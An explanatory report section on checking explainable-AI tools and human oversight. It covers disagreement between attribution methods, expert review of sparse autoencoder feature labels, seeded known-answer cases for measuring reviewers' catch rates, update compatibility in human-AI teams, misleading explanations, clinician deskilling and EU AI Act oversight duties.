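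Karvonen and colleagues also found that ordinary Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five predictors. They suggest that the tasks explain why this result differs from Mayne's. Mayne's models made routine decisions from short lists of facts, and an explanation could name the few that mattered. CHIVE selects for surprising behaviour, so an ordinary explanation is more likely to miss the cause. CHIVE's predictors also read the model's whole response before they saw any further explanation, while Mayne's started with only the answer.

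Training the Qwen models to write better explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the new explanations confidently described the effects of particular edits and were often wrong about them.

The two groups also disagree about whether a model has an advantage in explaining its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on the same amount of data about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both results could be right, since a small advantage in explaining a routine decision might not appear when the behaviour is strange and both models have learned from thousands of examples of it.

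## Noticing failure once the tool is in use

The tests described so far need a known answer, or at least a model that the tester can rerun under controlled conditions. In daily work, the right answer often comes late or never. A bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have. The people responsible for the tool therefore have to rely on indirect signals, each of which can look normal while the tool is failing.

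### When explanation methods disagree

An engineer can compare two feature attribution methods on the same prediction without knowing the right answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly ignored the raw scores, which are on different scales, and compared the top features, their order and their signs.

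Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Debt (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Job (+) |
| 4 | Job (+) | Age (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, here 4/4 = 1. Rank agreement also requires the same position, which only income and debt have, so it is 0.5. Sign agreement requires the same sign but not the same position, and is 0.75. Signed rank agreement requires both, and is 0.25 because only debt qualifies. A dashboard could therefore report perfect or very poor agreement for the same two explanations, depending on which measure it uses.

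The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a classifier that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods had a signed rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked the pixels in unrelated orders (0.001).

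These numbers should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The news texts averaged about 44 words, and two random orderings of 44 words match at about 2% of positions, so a rank agreement of 0.08 would be low but above chance. On criminal records with seven features, the researchers compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6 however bad the methods were.

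Two methods can also disagree when both are right. Suppose a model outputs 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient ranks a first, because a small change in a changes the output three times as much as the same change in b. Gradient × input ranks b first, because b contributes 10 to the output and a contributes 3. As this example would suggest, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. An engineer who sees a conflict should first check whether the methods measure the same thing.

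Few people seem to do this. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. Common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that one explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is particularly risky because it discards the explanations that could reveal a surprising fault.

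In the paper, 14 participants said they had encountered disagreements between explanations at work. Of these, 12 (86%) relied on arbitrary heuristics or had no way to resolve the disagreements. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

Agreement between explanation methods is no safer as a signal if someone has trained the model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This may give users more consistent explanations, but two methods that agree after such training no longer independently support each other.

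### Sorting 16,384 features by agreement

The labels of sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, because nobody has a list of correct labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system that uses agreement to help experts check them. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each label a feature, and three metrics score how well each label separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. An expert then works through three stages:

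1. **Structural soundness.** The expert compares pairs of features with similar directions and looks for "incoherent splitting", where two features divide one concept arbitrarily. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but left out "state", which had its own feature.
2. **Explanation adequacy.** The expert reads passages that activate a feature, compares the pattern with the three labels and their scores, and marks the feature "well-explained" if they fit.
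3. **Failure attribution.** For the remaining features, the expert decides what went wrong. The labels may have missed a pattern in the spelling ("missed syntax") or in the topic or tone ("missed context"), or the passages may have no common pattern ("noisy activation").

The five diagnoses call for different repairs. An engineer can fix a missed pattern by rewriting the label, but fixing noisy activation requires retraining the autoencoder. The expert diagnoses only a small number of the 16,384 features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest.

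Three experts each tried this on an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, spending about two hours and making 138 to 168 judgements. After the classifier was applied, each expert's results had 45% to 51% of the features in "well-explained" and 43% to 46% in "noisy activation". The experts disagreed widely about the rarer failures, with 70 cases of missed syntax in one session and 1,187 in another.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had given a final diagnosis by hand. One of the researchers labelled these with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They scored accuracy with macro-F1. For each diagnosis, this combines the share of features given the diagnosis that should have received it with the share of features that should have received it that did. It then averages the results over the five diagnoses. A perfect score is 1.

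| Who made the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

A single expert did barely better than the automatic scores overall, but made different errors. The automatic scores identified only 10% of the noisy features and rated 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. An engineer who relied on the scores alone would have trusted many labels for features that had no consistent meaning.

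The improvement from pooling experts is less impressive than it looks, because every feature in the reference set had a hand-made diagnosis from at least one of the three, so the pooled result contains none of the classifier's guesses. Each expert's hand-made diagnoses alone scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 0.62 therefore measures people's judgement of 233 features and is weak evidence about the other 16,151. Those may be easier to diagnose, since the system deliberately sent experts the ambiguous ones, but nobody checked whether they are.

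### Why explainers can agree and be wrong

Agreement among explainers is good evidence that a label is right only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three explainers each give the wrong label 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases and all three are right in 0.8³ = 51%. A unanimous label is then wrong less than 2% of the time.

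Now suppose the three share a flaw that makes them all give the same wrong label in 15% of cases, and that their other errors are independent. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, but a unanimous label is now wrong about 17% of the time, so it is only slightly more reliable than a single label. The engineer can't tell this from the agreement rate, which has risen from 52% to 86%.

Language models can easily acquire shared habits, because developers train them on similar text and often for similar kinds of answer. If all three explainers tend to look for topics, they might all label a feature that responds to words ending in "-ology" as "science". The metrics might not reveal the mistake either, since most of those words appear in texts about science. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, and added the metrics as a separate check. But one of the three explainers,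 Llama, also ran two of the three metrics, so that check is not fully separate.

The display can also pass the bias on to the expert. One of the three experts read the agreed labels before the passages and later reversed three diagnoses, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring (sticking too closely to the first thing one sees). The other two formed their own view first and didn't have this problem. The researchers recommend building the tool so that everyone has to read the passages first.

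### Mixing in cases with known answers

Airports have a more direct way to check people whose mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a prohibited item to the X-ray image of a real bag. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that recording screeners' decisions on these images gives their detection rate. Screeners also get feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. People miss more threats when threats are rare, so the added images may help keep screeners alert.

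A bank or hospital could do something similar with an explanation aid. It would keep old cases in which the model was wrong and the right answer is now known, and mix them into the normal queue with the explanations users would have seen. The catch rate is the share of these wrong outputs that a person rejects. The queue also needs old cases in which the model was right, to reveal anyone who rejects everything.

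Suppose the bank wants each loan officer to catch 90% of the seeded errors and wants to know if someone has fallen to 70%. It raises an alarm when the officer misses too many. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm in each case:

| Seeded errors | Alarm if the officer misses | Chance of alarm at 90% | Chance of alarm at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 62% |
| 25 | 6 or more | 3% | 81% |
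| 40 | 8 or more | 4% | 94% |

About 25 seeded errors are enough by the usual standards of research, and at one per working day, they take five weeks. But if 200 officers all catch 90% of seeded errors, the same rule would still wrongly flag six or seven of them each round, so a flag should lead to more testing before anyone blames the officer.

Comparing two measured rates takes more cases. To tell whether a team's catch rate differs before and after some change, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each period is roughly

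n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 90% and 70%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 60. For 90% and 80%, it gives nearly 200. Smaller declines are therefore hard to see in one person's results, though a department can detect them quickly by pooling its cases. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends aggregating data before judging a screener. It also recommends using a large library of images that represent the items screeners have to find, and accounting for each image's difficulty.

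The library of seeded errors is the main weakness when a bank or hospital copies the method, because it contains only mistakes that somebody eventually discovered. The mistakes that an explanation hides best are the least likely to be included, so a team could catch 95% of the seeded errors and still miss most of the new ones. Users may also learn to recognise old cases, for instance by an outdated form. Software also has to intercept each seeded case before anyone acts on it, which is easy for a suitcase on a screen but harder for a patient's record that several departments share.

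### When a better model makes the team worse

Users learn where a model tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients, so she no longer checks those predictions. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts the new model's errors.

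The test was a game in which crowd workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended answers and was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that players could learn from the results, such as being wrong about every blue square. Halfway through 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin's mistakes after the update were a subset of the old ones, and for others they included new kinds.

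When the update introduced new kinds of mistake, players did worse than with no update at all. When it only removed mistakes, they did better. The payoffs make clear why. A player who has learned the original rule perfectly accepts the 80% of answers that are right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that all of the updated model's mistakes, 15% of objects, fall among those the player used to trust. A player who keeps following the old rule now earns

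0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

per object. Even someone who learned the new rule perfectly would earn only 3.4 cents, so the update offers a gain of 0.2 cents and risks a loss of 3. The heavy penalty for errors exaggerates the effect compared with work where mistakes are cheap. The players also saw the result of every decision, so they could relearn the rule much faster than a doctor could.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

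C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

In the example above, the old model is right on 80% of objects and both models are right on the same 65%, so C is 0.65/0.80, or 0.81. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always made the classifier better, but C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so ordinary ones may be more compatible.

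A developer can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. The new loss is L + λD, where L is the usual training loss, D is the loss on those cases alone, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible while reducing accuracy only slightly. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, and improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some people.

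Developers can also look for new errors without labelling everything again. If the old and new versions give the same output on 940 of the last 1,000 cases, any new error must be among the other 60. An expert can review those before release, and the developer can warn users about any group of cases where the model has become worse. The explanations need the same comparison, since an update may leave an output unchanged but alter the heat map or reason that users have learned to read.

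### What users learn from the aid

Users can make good decisions with a tool while learning something false from it. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve with or without help from GPT-4o, then six more alone. The AI's answer was always right, but for one group its explanation described features of a different style, using details visible in the photograph. At the end, everyone described the three styles in words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

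| Help with the twelve photographs | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The paper's abstract describes a "misinformation effect" that impaired people's ability to do the task, but the evidence for this effect is weak. People who had seen incorrect explanations were not significantly less accurate afterwards than any other group, and they were more accurate than people who had received no help. The difference closest to significance was with people who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.085). In the preprint, also called *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) counted this result as support for their hypothesis, but in the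 journal version they report that the data do not support it.

There is somewhat better evidence that the explanations damaged people's understanding. People who saw the explanations gave significantly worse descriptions of the styles than people who saw only the answers (p = 0.046), though not significantly worse than the other two groups. With 40 people per group and a session of about 15 minutes, the experiment can't show whether the damage lasts.

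Even so, it illustrates a failure that an employer would miss by monitoring only the decisions staff make with the tool. People given incorrect explanations were right 86% of the time while they had help, about as often as people who saw only the answers. To notice the failure, the employer would have to ask staff to do some cases alone, or to explain how they tell the cases apart.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors' skill over months at Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients after the centres introduced it than before. We would expect this if doctors had come to depend on the software. But the researchers compared two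 periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed. The software also marks suspicious places without giving reasons, so we can't tell from this study whether explanations would slow the loss of skill or speed it up.

### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to supply them in a form that lets human overseers interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

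These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

The article calls for providers to make awareness possible but sets no limit on how often people may accept wrong outputs. A provider might try to comply by keeping a warning on the screen, but the evidence that general warnings change behaviour is weak and mixed. With seeded cases, the provider and the organisation using the system could measure how often people catch wrong outputs, which is much better evidence that someone is overseeing the system.
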